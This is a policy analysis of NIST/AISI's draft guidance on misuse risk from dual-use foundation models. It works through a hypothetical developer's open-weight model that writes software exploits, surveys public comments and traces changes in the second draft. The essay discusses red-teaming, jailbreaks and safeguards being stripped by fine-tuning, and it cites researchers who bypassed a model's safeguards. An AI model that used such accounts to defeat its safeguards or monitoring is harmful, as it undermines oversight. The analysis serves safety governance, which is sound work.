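Halden could have foreseen this before it trained the model. Its forecast ranged from 30% to 80%, and even 30% implies about 11 points of added risk. At that stage, practice 3.2 requires a calculation only for theft. A developer that plans to publish its weights should also do the calculation for their release, or it may pay to train a model that it can't release under its own rules. The roadmap in practice 2.2 would be a natural place for this calculation.

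### Which practices still work

Halden can carry out most of the 21 practices, but most of the practices can protect the public from this model only until Halden releases the weights.

| Practices | Do they work with published weights? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1–1.3, 2.1–2.2: threats, forecasts, limits and roadmap | Before release only | Halden can revise its limit later, but can't apply it to a model that people already have |
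| 3.1–3.3: theft | Before release only | Until it publishes, Halden may still decide that the model is too dangerous, and a thief would take that choice away |
| 4.1–4.2: capability tests and red-teaming | Before release only | A bad result can stop a release but can't reverse one |
| 5.1–5.3: safeguards and the release decision | Before release only | Halden can change the training or cancel the release; safeguards on its servers don't travel with the weights |
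| 6.1–6.2: monitoring and response | Mostly fail | Halden can't see how people use their copies, close their accounts or switch the model off |
| 6.3–6.5: staff reports, safe harbor and bounties | Yes | People can still find and report flaws, though Halden can't repair every copy |
| 7.1–7.3: reports, accountability and incidents | Yes | Halden can still publish what it knows, but will rely on others to tell it about incidents |

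Thirteen practices work only before the weights are released, six still work afterwards, and two mostly fail. Practice 6.4, one of the six, becomes easier after release because researchers who have the weights can make a version with fewer safeguards themselves and don't need an account that Halden could close.

Some monitoring is still possible. The draft's introduction cites *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024), which divides 15 measures among the developers of open models, the people who adapt them, the sites that host them and the companies that build apps on them. The paper uses the example of intimate imagery made without consent. A developer can screen its training data, a hosting site can enforce its rules against models tailored to produce such images, and an app can detect the images and let users report them.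 AISI could have mentioned measures of this kind in 6.1.6.

There are more candidate methods now. Tse and colleagues suggest studying abuse of similar hosted models, inspecting altered versions on public sites, and sharing warnings between companies. Casper and colleagues describe methods for inferring from a model's weights which earlier model it came from, so Halden might recognize a renamed copy. But Halden can only do this if someone puts the copy where it can be found. A gang that runs the model on its own computers and tells nobody would escape all of these methods. The problem also extends beyond open weights. NIST (2026) reviewed the monitoring of AI systems after deployment and still found gaps and repeated calls for more guidance.

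### The decision before release

In Objective 5, AISI applied the same test to deploying a model through an API and to releasing its weights. With a hosted model, the decision to deploy is one of several, and Halden changed its decision when a new jailbreak appeared. After publishing the weights, Halden could still recalculate the risk, but doing so would not affect the copies already released.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that this irreversibility makes everything a developer does before release more important. For Halden, it means the estimate has to cover the rest of the model's useful life, including jailbreaks not yet discovered and software not yet written. Under recommendation 4.2.9, a developer that hosts its model could declare its red-team results valid for six months and then test again, but once weights are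 published, no later test can end the exposure.

This implies a larger margin of safety, although AISI never said so directly. In recommendation 5.3.2, it suggested a larger margin for less certain risks, and an estimate that has to hold for years is less certain than one for six months. Tse and colleagues explicitly argue that developers should treat an open-weight model as having crossed a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, but like AISI, they don't say how much lower.

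Halden can at least calculate that, to stay within its limit of 2 added points of risk, the model can give each gang at most about a 5% chance of getting a working exploit with every safeguard removed. Keeping half the limit as a margin would lower that to about 2.5%. The model gives each gang a 60% chance, so no plausible change to the margin would bring it within the limit.

Halden could still choose a more limited release, which AISI also suggested. Z.AI, a Chinese developer that co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to the framework, vetted security partners tested the model first, then more people got access, including through an API, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This fits AISI's suggestion in Appendix B of expanding access gradually, and it gives a developer time to find problems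 while it can still withhold the weights. But publishing the weights is no easier to reverse after a gradual release than after an immediate one. Early use may also be a poor guide to later use, because the vetted partners are unlikely to include malicious users such as ransomware gangs.

All of this relies heavily on tests, which are much better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." A developer that hosts its own model can partly make up for this by monitoring the model after deployment.

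Developers have also been slow to run the tests that 4.1.6 and 4.2.8 imply. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harmful purposes before release to see what an attacker could get out of it. Zhang writes that the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, OpenAI's leading hosted model, on a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting, and that other open-weight models did about as well. OpenAI thus learned both how capable the model was and how it compared with what people could already download. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from January 2025 to April 2026. Only one met all four of the paper's proposed standards for testing such models, and most met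 none.

### Was the draft neutral?

There is a good case that AISI was neutral between open and closed release. It did not tell developers to keep their weights private. The practices are optional, AISI said that some may not suit every context, and a developer can reach the same objective another way. A developer takes benefits into account when setting its risk threshold, and openness has many. AISI was also wary of selling fine-tuning through an API, which developers of closed models do.

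Even Objective 3, on theft, allows for open release. AISI wanted developers to prevent theft "where doing so is necessary to manage misuse risk," which would exclude a model that is safe for anyone to have. AISI's warning about training applied to models whose safety relies on secrecy. The glossary defines model theft as unauthorized access, so a developer's decision to give the weights away doesn't count as theft.

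Recommendation 1.2.1 may be the strongest evidence of neutrality, because it has developers estimate a model's marginal risk. Suppose a rival's open-weight model already gave each of the 20 gangs a 55% chance of getting a working exploit. The yearly risk from the gangs would then be nearly 20% even if Halden didn't publish its weights. If a gang with both models did no better than with Halden's alone, publication would add only about 1.6 percentage points, which is within the limit. By January 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report* (2025), there was high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged this way.

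Some commenters, including Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, instead read the draft's structure as favoring closed release, whatever AISI intended. Ball (2024), in *Comment on NIST/AISI AI 800-1*, counted 14 example safeguards in Appendix B and judged nine fully incompatible with open release. That is a little harsh, because Halden could do four of the nine before publishing: expand access gradually, restrict the unreleased model to certain staff, limit who inside the company can reach the weights, and decide whether to offer fine-tuning through an API. The other five are incompatible with open release, including the filters, the limits on users and the power to withdraw the model.

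The freedom to use alternatives is also limited, since a substitute is supposed to work at least as well as what it replaces. Halden could ask hosting sites to look for altered copies of its model, but it couldn't honestly claim that this was as good as reading its own logs. AISI also presented openness unevenly, putting the loss of monitoring and response in the main text and the benefits for innovation and research in an endnote.

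On balance, the draft was neutral about models that pose little danger and favored closed release for dangerous ones. If Halden's model had written a working exploit in only 2% of trials, publishing it would have added about 0.8 points of risk, and Halden could have released the weights without safeguards. At 60%, Halden could release the model only by keeping control of it. Most of this difference in treatment reflects what developers can actually do after release, and guidance that hid it would have been worse.

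AISI gave open-weight developers little help, which is harder to defend. The draft made five recommendations on how hosted developers could monitor for misuse, but only suggested that open-weight developers find another approach. NIST evidently knew this part needed work, since it asked the public about release methods. Ball and other commenters wrote a good deal on that question, and AISI rewrote several of these passages for the second draft.

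## September 2024: public comments on the first draft

The comment period for the first draft closed on September 9, 2024, and NIST counted submissions from more than 70 experts. Others shared Ball's view that AISI had written the draft with hosted models in mind. Open-source groups and trade associations complained that it asked for things an open developer can't do, while several AI safety groups thought it left every developer too free to set its own limits. Some of these objections described the draft accurately, but others treated it as stricter than it was.

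### Monitoring and withdrawal

The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies, universities and nonprofits that promotes open AI development, made the fullest case for open developers. It objected to advice under Objectives 5 and 6 that a developer be able to "rescind model access, monitor its usage, or moderate its behavior." A developer that has published its weights can't do these things. In the Alliance's view, trying to do them would also involve the developer in the affairs of independent businesses that use the model.

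Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser and funds open-source AI projects, called Objectives 3, 5 and 6 "fundamentally misaligned" with open-source AI. It added that collecting data from models that people run on their own computers would probably violate their privacy. Mozilla also questioned what "deployment" means for a project that keeps its code and weights public throughout development. The people who put the model to use may have no connection with its developers.

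The draft partly addresses this complaint. The U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) recommended monitoring only where possible and made allowances for developers who can't do it. Objective 5 covers any action that increases access to a model, including "releasing its weights." A project like the one Mozilla describes could therefore assess the risk before it first uploads weights, and again before it uploads more capable ones. But AISI named no alternatives to monitoring, so the complaint is fair in substance.

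The Alliance suggested that, before release, open developers could red-team a model, fine-tune it to behave better and prepare safety tools for the people who will adapt it. After release, they could collect reports of harmful outputs, pay bounties for flaws and fix problems in later versions. These measures are sensible, but none would withdraw a dangerous model from circulation.

Ball asked for guidance on methods that stop users from easily removing safeguards through fine-tuning. Such guidance might help more, because developers would apply these methods before release and wouldn't need to control copies of the model afterward. In a joint comment, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, and Data & Society, a research institute, cautioned that research on these methods was at an early stage and that nobody yet knew how well they would hold up (CDT and Data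 & Society, 2024).

Ball thought Objective 3, on theft, implied that a developer who publishes weights has failed to meet it. The draft doesn't imply this, because AISI asked developers to plan protections against theft only "if necessary to manage misuse risk." Mozilla proposed replacing "model theft" with "Unauthorized Model Replication" or "Malicious Model Adaptation," but "Unauthorized Model Replication" fits open models no better, since their licenses generally allow copying. The Alliance asked AISI to say that confidentiality matters only for proprietary models with a significant risk of theft. That statement would need an exception for a developer that intends to publish a model but is still testing whether it should.

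### Was Objective 5 hostile to open release?

Jung (2024), a lawyer at the technology-policy think tank TechFreedom, wrote the harshest comment. *Comments of TechFreedom* called the guidance "inherently hostile" to open models. Under Objective 5, a developer should increase access only once it has adequately managed the risk of misuse. Publishing weights gives everyone, including criminals, nearly full access, so many of the risks are inherent in open release. Many of the safeguards in Appendix B limit access. Jung concluded that an open developer following the draft would have to modify, delay or cancel its release.

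The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group with nearly 400 member companies, reached a milder version of the same conclusion. SIIA (2024) wrote that Objective 5 would be extremely difficult for any developer and "even harder (if not impossible)" for developers of open models. It expected people to read "managing" a risk as reducing the possibility of harm to zero.

The minimum AISI set was that the risk be "within the organization's risk tolerance," not that it be zero, and SIIA itself called that benchmark subjective. Jung's conclusion is also too broad, because a developer following the draft would have to withhold its weights only if the risk exceeded the limit the developer had set, as Halden's did. It is hard to see what better advice AISI could have given in that case. A critic would have to show that developers following the draft would set the limit too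 low or measure the risk wrongly, and the argument about marginal risk was largely about these questions.

### Marginal risk

Jung wrote that AISI had ignored marginal risk and had mentioned weighing benefits only once, in a note on the last page. The second claim is wrong, because under practice 2.1 AISI also told developers to "weigh potential benefits against the misuse risks" when they set thresholds. TechFreedom went further in its press statement, *NIST Draft Guidance Inherently Hostile to Open Source AI Models*, saying the draft "ignores the benefits of open source altogether," although Jung's own comment quotes the note in which AISI mentions benefits for innovation and research.

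Jung saw something like marginal-risk analysis in practices 1.3 and 4.1, which have developers compare a new model with existing ones. But those comparisons are meant to estimate what the new model can do. The passage relevant to marginal risk is in practice 1.2, where AISI has developers estimate how much a model would help an attacker "compared to alternative resources that are available to that actor."

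The Frontier Model Forum (2024), an industry-supported nonprofit that works on safety practices for the most advanced models, welcomed the comparison in this passage but pointed out that AISI never called it marginal risk, and asked whether that was what AISI meant. This objection is better founded than Jung's. AISI intended the impact assessments from practice 1.2 to inform the thresholds in practice 2.1, and the thresholds to inform the release decision in practice 5.3, but a reader has to put the three practices together to see that marginal risk affects the decision. The Forum also thought marginal risk was the wrong measure for some harms. With a biased model, for example, it matters more whether the model is biased at all than whether it is more biased than the alternatives.

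Several groups wanted AISI to match NTIA, which had endorsed marginal risk in its report on open weights. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked NIST to compare the two documents systematically and make them consistent. The two agencies' positions are compatible, though Jung called them "irreconcilable." NTIA asked whether the government should restrict the release of weights, while AISI asked how a developer should decide whether to release its own. A government can reasonably decline to ban something that a careful company should choose not to do. However, the agencies are part of the same department and could have used the same vocabulary.

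The most substantial proposal came from four researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, including Sayash Kapoor, a lead author of the paper on marginal risk that AISI had cited. They asked AISI to revise Objective 5 so that developers would consider alternatives to delaying a release that adds little risk, such as helping likely targets defend themselves (Princeton CITP, 2024). They also warned that attackers may not need a better model, because they can sometimes get a similar improvement by building better software around an old one or running it many more times.

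Suppose attackers can already download a model that writes a working exploit in 15% of attempts, and Halden wants to publish one that succeeds in 60%. The difference on a single attempt is 45 percentage points. But if attempts are independent and the attackers can tell which exploits work, 20 attempts give them about a 96% chance of success with the old model and almost 100% with the new one, a difference of only 4 points. Halden would then greatly overestimate the marginal risk by comparing single attempts. But repetition helps little if a model keeps failing in the same way, so Halden would have to test how much repeated attempts improve each model's success rate.

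The researchers also recommended updating marginal risk assessments as developers publish more capable models, which keeps the comparison accurate. They didn't propose a limit on the total risk that could build up over many releases.

### Responsibility for what others do

AISI wrote that companies adapting or deploying a model had important roles but were "not the focus of this document." The AI Alliance feared that developers would have to "micromanage" those companies. It described seven steps that a business takes to build a product on somebody else's language model, from defining the task to monitoring the finished system, and noted that each can add or reduce risks. The risk also depends on the task. A model can do less damage summarizing a restaurant's lunch options than summarizing terrorist threats, and its original developer may not know about either use.

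SIIA argued that the risk of misuse depends heavily on who uses a model and how, and contrasted the draft with NIST's guidance on generative AI, which covers the whole life of a system. The Chamber thought the draft placed unrealistic responsibilities on developers. Mozilla objected that AISI had assumed a single company with continuous knowledge of its earlier models, whereas many people modify open models, combine them and release them under new names and licenses. Mozilla asked, for example, whether four models with four billion parameters each would together count as a dual-use foundation model.

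The draft does have this narrow focus, but AISI also encouraged everyone in the supply chain to share information and reduce risk, and it did not make developers responsible for everything others do. The Alliance's example also concerns businesses that want their products to work properly. A ransomware gang that downloads a model is its own deployer and will ignore any advice to deployers. Only the first developer can decide whether the gang gets the weights, which is a good reason to address that developer first.

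Some commenters suggested practical ways to include third parties in the guidance. The Center for American Progress (2024), a policy institute, wanted safety recommendations for them under each objective. CDT and Data & Society reported that fine-tuning on seemingly harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards, so a company might make a model easier to misuse without realizing it. They recommended that developers warn deployers about this and give them tools for testing and filtering. Meta had done so for its Llama models and Google for its Gemma models, and CDT and Data & Society asked AISI to add the practice to the example safeguards in Appendix B.

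Princeton CITP proposed that developers also work with the likely targets of an attack. A developer could give the makers of critical software early access to a model so they can find and fix flaws, or help social media companies detect text that the model wrote. Early access suits open-weight models particularly well because the developer can provide it before releasing the model. Several months before release, Halden could give its model to the company that makes the hospitals' remote-access software. The benefit would depend on how many flaws the company found and how quickly hospitals installed the fixes. Helping companies detect text is less effective, as the researchers acknowledged, because more sophisticated attackers can switch to open-weight models.

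### The cost to small developers

Mozilla wrote that the practices put "a disproportionate burden" on everyone except a handful of very large AI companies. A university laboratory or volunteer project may not have the staff to write threat profiles, hire a red team and keep records of each practice. AISI advised developers to estimate a model's dangers by comparing it with similar models, but that is difficult for such groups if other companies don't publish their test results. Some projects have no management to set a risk tolerance. Mozilla suggested different requirements for different levels of size or impact, but acknowledged that this might add risk.

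AISI said that an individual practice "may not be appropriate for all contexts," but it didn't say which ones a small developer could skip, so the objection is largely right about the text. The proposed remedy is harder to accept if the levels depend on a developer's size, because a dangerous model can do the same harm whether 10 people made it or 10,000. Mozilla's other suggestion, basing the levels on impact, is better.

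Five researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) who wanted stricter guidance made a similar proposal (Schuett, Williams and colleagues, 2024). They counted at least 180 publicly released models that used self-supervised training and had tens of billions of parameters. They thought few if any of these posed serious risks, but worried that the vague definition might make some companies too cautious. They recommended the most extensive practices for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold taken from Executive Order 14110, and lighter versions for the rest. The threshold is easy to check, though they called training computation an imperfect proxy for capability.

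SIIA argued that the guidance could burden developers even though it was voluntary. It said lawmakers had begun to write NIST guidance into statutes, and gave Colorado's new AI law as an example. A practice that AISI intended as a suggestion could become a duty, even if nobody yet knew how to carry it out. This is a good reason to state clearly which practices are established and which are experimental, but a weaker reason to omit the experimental ones, because developers need some advice in the meantime.

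### What to do about immature tests

Commenters on every side thought AISI had been too confident about the science. AISI had listed seven difficulties in measuring misuse risk, and the AI Alliance complained that it then gave advice as if developers had already solved them. SIIA wanted AISI to label practices "aspirational" if no technical guidance existed for them. CDT and Data & Society said some risks might have no reliable safeguards, let alone reliable methods of testing them.

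The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, made the same criticism in its comment (MIRI, 2024). It thought some measurements were so uncertain that they might not be useful for making decisions, and that the draft's language implied more assurance than anyone could provide.

These commenters drew opposite conclusions. The Alliance wanted more research instead of recommendations that depend on methods nobody has. CDT and Data & Society worried that developers might withhold a model because they couldn't eliminate its risks, even if its benefits clearly outweighed those risks. They thought this concern was particularly important for open-weight models. MIRI argued that a test can underestimate a model as well as overestimate it, and that this uncertainty may make wide release of powerful models inappropriate.

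MIRI has the better argument about decisions that nobody can reverse, such as publishing weights. But MIRI didn't say what makes a model "powerful" or how much certainty would be enough. Tests will always leave some doubt, so a developer could follow this advice and never publish a capable model. The public would then lose the benefits of open release even where the model would have done no harm.

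The Chamber complained more narrowly that AISI had not provided the specific guidance on red-teaming that the executive order required. That is only partly true. AISI gave nine recommendations on choosing a red team, setting its goal and interpreting its results, but said much less about how the team should do the testing.

### Proposals for stricter limits

MIRI and the GovAI researchers commented most on model weights. MIRI asked AISI to recommend that developers of powerful models consider only reversible forms of deployment and prioritize API access over publishing the weights. It also wanted developers to have a protocol for quickly withdrawing a model that turned out to be unacceptably dangerous, though for an open-weight model this could only stop further downloads.

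Schuett and colleagues wanted AISI to treat developers of open models differently because these models bring substantial benefits as well as greater misuse risk. They proposed that these developers consider alternatives to publishing the weights, assess the risks of highly capable models more extensively, and choose not to publish any model "more capable than all existing models."

The last rule is unusually concrete. It would leave room for open models that trail well behind the leading hosted ones, and give people time to learn about new dangers while the hosted models' owners can still switch them off. But it relies on general capability, which may be a poor guide to misuse. A model might be the best at translation but useless for ransomware attacks. A less capable model also isn't necessarily safe to publish. If a hosted model writes better exploits than Halden's but its owner blocks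 most attempts to misuse it, Halden could still add a great deal of risk by publishing its second-ranked model without safeguards.

MIRI objected to AISI's phrase "organization's risk thresholds" because it thought developers should not set these thresholds alone. It wanted independent experts and the public to scrutinize them, and ideally qualified third parties to set or approve them. For example, a developer might promise not to deploy a model in any way that carries more than a one-in-1,000 chance of causing over 1,000 deaths. MIRI admitted that there were no good ways to tell whether a model had crossed such a threshold, so it also asked for "red lines," firm commitments to stop development or limit deployment if a model reaches a given result on a specific test.

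CDT and Data & Society asked for a more modest change, which AISI could have made easily. The record described in Practice 2.1 includes a developer's thresholds but not how it arrived at them. The two groups expected some developers to exaggerate a model's benefits, and wanted developers to document how they had weighed benefits, costs and risks. They also argued that developers should revise their tolerance for risk as they learn more about the model. That is reasonable, but the record would need to include every revision. Otherwise a developer could raise its limit after a bad test and present the new limit as its original judgment.

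MIRI wanted an independently assessed safety case for the most severe risks. Schuett and colleagues at GovAI recommended safety cases for all of the most capable models. A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Nuclear plants and aircraft already have them. Schuett and colleagues thought AISI had listed most of the ingredients, such as thresholds, risk estimates and safeguards, but had not asked developers to combine them into one argument that outsiders could examine. An early safety case could make just two claims: that a model is acceptably safe if it is below certain capability thresholds, and that the model in question is below them.

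A safety case could expose a missing step in the developer's reasoning and would state the conditions under which its conclusion no longer holds, but it would not make the underlying tests more reliable. If the model's weights were open, the developer would also have to argue for safety without relying on filters or account bans, which would show readers how much the safety argument had depended on them.

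Schuett and colleagues also asked for a written safety framework like those leading companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They wanted direct reports to the government about dangers it might need to prepare for, and incident reports that included near misses, in which a system could have caused harm but didn't.

*Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concentrated on how AISI had organized its advice. IAPS wanted the objectives to follow the life of a model, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident, and wanted AISI to add a separate objective for responding to misuse. It also wanted developers to measure what a model can do both alone and with tools. AISI had already told testers to optimize the whole system as an attacker might, but a separate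 result for the model alone would show how much the tools contributed.

The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) praised the draft's thresholds, whistleblower protections and safe harbors. The advocacy group asked AISI to identify the intended audience of each document and to add a roadmap showing when developers should carry out each practice. Like MIRI, it hoped for later guidance on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

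Three comments dealt with AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through many actions with little human instruction. Princeton CITP wanted developers to test models as parts of agents built for attack, and to release the test environments so that outsiders could compare models. Schuett and colleagues pointed out that a developer may not recognize misuse from an agent's outputs alone. They suggested that the developer might have to monitor the agent's effects on the world, and that agents could identify themselves to the services they use. The Center for Data Innovation, in its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), was concerned about misuse that spreads through networks of agents. It also requested a mechanism for reporting incidents, which AISI had largely covered in practice 7.3, and guidelines tailored to open and closed models, which AISI had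 not provided.

### Bias and privacy

AISI wrote that the draft "does not address other important risks" such as bias, discrimination and hallucination. CDT and Data & Society objected that people can misuse a model to discriminate. They cited researchers who had bypassed a model's safeguards and got it to respond to a request for a video game that rewarded violence against minority groups. They also argued that developers can't manage the harms on AISI's own list without understanding who suffers from them. Nonconsensual intimate imagery disproportionately targets women and LGBTQ people. Automated filters for training data often remove a disproportionate number of images of LGBTQ people, so a badly designed safeguard could harm the same groups it should protect.

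*Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024), from the privacy research and advocacy group EPIC, described attacks that deliberately introduce bias into a model, for example to distort financial decisions. It also described attacks that reveal whether a person's data was in the training set, or infer sensitive facts about that person. Researchers had shown that such attacks work on both open and closed models. EPIC wanted developers to include data breaches and injected bias in their threat profiles, and red teams to test for privacy flaws. It also asked AISI to set out the benefits and limits of openness, but took no position on whether developers should publish weights.

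Deliberate discrimination is misuse in the ordinary sense of the word, but AISI excluded bias as a category without explaining where such cases belonged. AISI could reply that other NIST documents cover bias and that a shorter list of harms is easier to manage. That reply is more convincing for a model that is accidentally unfair to job applicants than for deliberate discrimination.

### How much to publish

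Under Objectives 4 and 7, AISI wanted developers to describe their tests in enough detail for others to reproduce them, and to publish regular reports on misuse risk. The Frontier Model Forum warned that too much detail could help attackers get past safeguards. Published test questions can also end up in the training data of later models and inflate their scores. The Forum suggested publishing some questions and keeping the rest secret. SIIA feared that the reports could become a "roadmap for malicious behavior" and expose companies to lawsuits. The Chamber asked AISI to clarify that it didn't expect developers to make their documentation public.

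AISI had already dealt with much of this. It asked for only a sample of the test data, let developers leave dangerous details out of public reports, and said they could share documentation with "select parties." MIRI wanted to reverse the default, so that developers would publish each document unless an assessment showed that doing so was dangerous. That would make it harder for a company to hide an embarrassing result by calling it sensitive. But the company would still do the assessment itself, so how much this would help depends on whether outsiders can check the assessment.

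### The changes commenters requested

The AI Alliance later said that NIST adopted many of its recommendations, and the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed several changes in line with the center's earlier feedback. The main requests follow, starting with those that bear most directly on open weights.

| | Requested change | Who asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Name marginal risk and say where it applies | AI Alliance, Frontier Model Forum, Jung, Mozilla, Princeton CITP, U.S. Chamber of Commerce |
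| 2 | Provide separate or adapted advice for open models | Ball, Center for Data Innovation, Jung, Mozilla, Schuett and colleagues |
| 3 | Give more weight to the benefits of open models | AI Alliance, CDT and Data & Society, Jung |
| 4 | Clarify how the advice on theft applies to open models | AI Alliance, Mozilla |
| 5 | Suggest ways to learn about misuse that open developers can use | AI Alliance, Mozilla |
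| 6 | Advise on safeguards that resist removal by fine-tuning | Ball |
| 7 | Prefer an API to publishing the weights of powerful models | MIRI |
| 8 | Advise against publishing models more capable than all existing ones | Schuett and colleagues |
| 9 | Set out what other companies in the supply chain should do | AI Alliance, Center for American Progress, Mozilla, SIIA, U.S. Chamber of Commerce |
| 10 | Have developers give deployers safety guides and tools | AI Alliance, CDT and Data & Society |
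| 11 | Have developers help likely targets defend themselves | Princeton CITP |
| 12 | Scale the practices to a project's size or impact, or a model's capability | Mozilla, Schuett and colleagues |
| 13 | State which practices are not yet feasible or reliable | MIRI, SIIA |
| 14 | Subject risk thresholds to outside review | MIRI |
| 15 | Document how developers weigh risks, costs and benefits | CDT and Data & Society |
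| 16 | Add capability thresholds or red lines, and safety cases | MIRI, Schuett and colleagues |
| 17 | Organize the objectives by stage, or show when each practice applies | Center for AI Policy, IAPS |
| 18 | Expand the advice on responding to misuse or withdrawing a model | IAPS, MIRI |
| 19 | Address AI agents | Center for Data Innovation, Princeton CITP, Schuett and colleagues |
| 20 | Bring bias and discrimination into scope | CDT and Data & Society, EPIC |
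| 21 | Add privacy and data security throughout | EPIC |
| 22 | Say who should receive each document | Center for AI Policy, MIRI |
| 23 | Say more about the dangers of publishing test details | Frontier Model Forum |

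## January 2025: how the second draft changed assessment and measurement

The U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) released the second draft on January 15, 2025, and took comments until March 15. In NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the agency listed five main changes:

- a new appendix on ways to test models;
- two more appendices, one on chemical and biological misuse and one on cyber misuse;
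- more emphasis on marginal risk;
- revisions to make the guidance more useful to developers of open models;
- advice for other organizations in the AI supply chain.

The three new appendices fill 33 pages and the main text about 22. According to the Federal Register's *Request for Comments on AISI's Draft Document* (2025), the draft still responded to Executive Order 14110, which President Trump rescinded five days later. AISI also cited an October 2024 national security memorandum in which President Biden told it to issue guidance on testing these models and managing their risks.

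AISI kept the seven objectives and cut the practices from 21 to 20. But it reworded much of the guidance, and some of the changes affect what a developer would do.

### Marginal risk and threat profiles

In the first draft, readers had to combine three practices to see how marginal risk applied. In the second draft's scope section, AISI stated that the guidance applies to "the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces." Under practice 1.3, a developer compares the model with the tools attackers already have, including existing models. This answers the Frontier Model Forum's question about whether AISI meant marginal risk.

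AISI did not suggest a fixed baseline or a limit on total risk, so it could still build up over many releases that each add little.

AISI also changed the threat profile, in which the developer should now set out the whole chain of tasks that leads to harm and how much the model would help with each. Halden's ransomware gangs, for example, have to get into a hospital's network, spread through it, lock the files and collect a ransom. The model's exploits help mainly with the first step. Writing down the other steps makes it easier to see where an attack might fail even with the model's help.

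For each profile, the developer estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. In the first draft, AISI focused on the damage a successful attacker would do and treated the number of attempts as a separate estimate.

### Proxy models

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's first draft suggested comparisons with existing models in two places, for forecasting and for testing. The second draft combined them and put them first, in practice 1.1. Proxy models are now deployed models that may have similar capabilities to the new one, and the developer studies them before writing any threat profiles.

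AISI wanted developers to favor widely used, well-studied proxy models and to find out how often people misuse them, how much the models help with real tasks, and whether their safeguards work. Less similar models can also be informative. If a weaker model already presents a certain risk, developers should prioritize measuring that risk in the new model.

Suppose Halden's previous model wrote a working exploit in 15% of trials, and 50,000 people have used it for a year. Under the first draft, Halden mainly needed the 15% figure. Under the second draft, it would also look for cases in which criminals had used the model and check whether its filters had caught that misuse. After testing the new model, Halden would use this record to judge what its test score means in practice (recommendation 4.1.8).

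This improves on the first draft because it gives developers some evidence about the gap between capability and harm, which was the weakest part of that draft. But Halden knows only about the misuse it detects, and other companies may not share their records. A year without a disaster is also little evidence about the risk of an event that Halden would expect once in 50 years. And if the old model was too weak to help the gangs, its clean record doesn't show that a stronger model would be safe.

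Starting from proxies could also lead a developer to overlook threats that no earlier model posed. AISI partly addressed this by suggesting that developers let experts experiment freely with unfinished versions of the new model.

### Safeguards instead of thresholds

In practice 2.1 of the first draft, AISI advised developers to set a risk limit for each threat profile. In the second draft, it instead advised them to match each dangerous capability they expect with the measures needed to manage it, and to record how they chose those measures and why they consider them adequate.

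Halden could now write that a model able to produce working exploits needs identity checks for security customers and a filter for attacks split over many requests. It would no longer have to set a limit of 2 percentage points on how much its model may add to the yearly chance of a major hospital attack. Its engineers can act on required safeguards more easily than on a percentage.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) describes a drawback of plans that tie safeguards to capabilities, which are now common in the industry. Without measuring risk directly, a company can't know how much its safeguards reduce that risk or show that they are sufficient. AISI avoided part of this problem by keeping risk estimates in the second draft, which still has developers assess each threat (practice 1.3) and estimate the "residual risk" that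 remains with safeguards in place (practice 5.2).

Developers no longer need a number to compare the estimate with. AISI kept the idea of an organization's "risk tolerances," and developers should still record that a release falls within them, but they can now follow every practice without setting their tolerances in advance. MIRI and the GovAI researchers had asked for firmer limits, but AISI loosened them.

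The margin of safety became harder to apply as a result. In the first draft, it was the gap between the estimated risk and the developer's tolerance. In the second, AISI described it as a buffer between the estimated risk and the risk expected in the real world. Halden could follow this by assuming that the true risk is 2.4 points when its estimate is 1.6, but it would still need a limit to judge whether 2.4 is too much.

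AISI softened two other passages. The first draft listed modifying, delaying, or canceling a release as options a developer should consider if it can't manage the risk, and AISI removed canceling from the second. AISI also replaced a statement that a developer might have to "not develop the model at all" with a mention of delaying development.

### Theft and disclosure

AISI renamed Objective 3 "Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary)." The first draft already included this qualification, but not in the heading, and some commenters had missed it.

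The change to the practices under that heading matters more. AISI dropped the separate practice of comparing the predicted risk from theft with the developer's tolerance before training. It kept the advice not to train a model that depends on secrecy unless theft is sufficiently unlikely, and added explicit advice to adjust or halt work when a developer learns that the risk has increased. Halden's early calculation, which led it to delay training for several months, would still be good practice under the second draft but would no longer be a distinct step.

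AISI also weakened the closest thing the guidance had to an outside check. Under practice 7.2 of the first draft, a developer shared its records with people who were independent of it and able to hold it to account. In the second draft, it shares them "as appropriate" with other developers, deployers and organizations in the supply chain, to advance the science of AI safety. Competitors may learn a lot from a developer's records, but they have less reason than an auditor to ask why it considered its safeguards adequate. AISI kept the public reports in practice 7.1 and extended them to tests that developers run after release.

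AISI responded to complaints about small developers and immature science by adding that implementation may vary with a developer's size and resources, and that some objectives may be impossible to fully achieve for now. It didn't say which practices a small developer could skip or which objectives it meant.

### Roles for eight other groups

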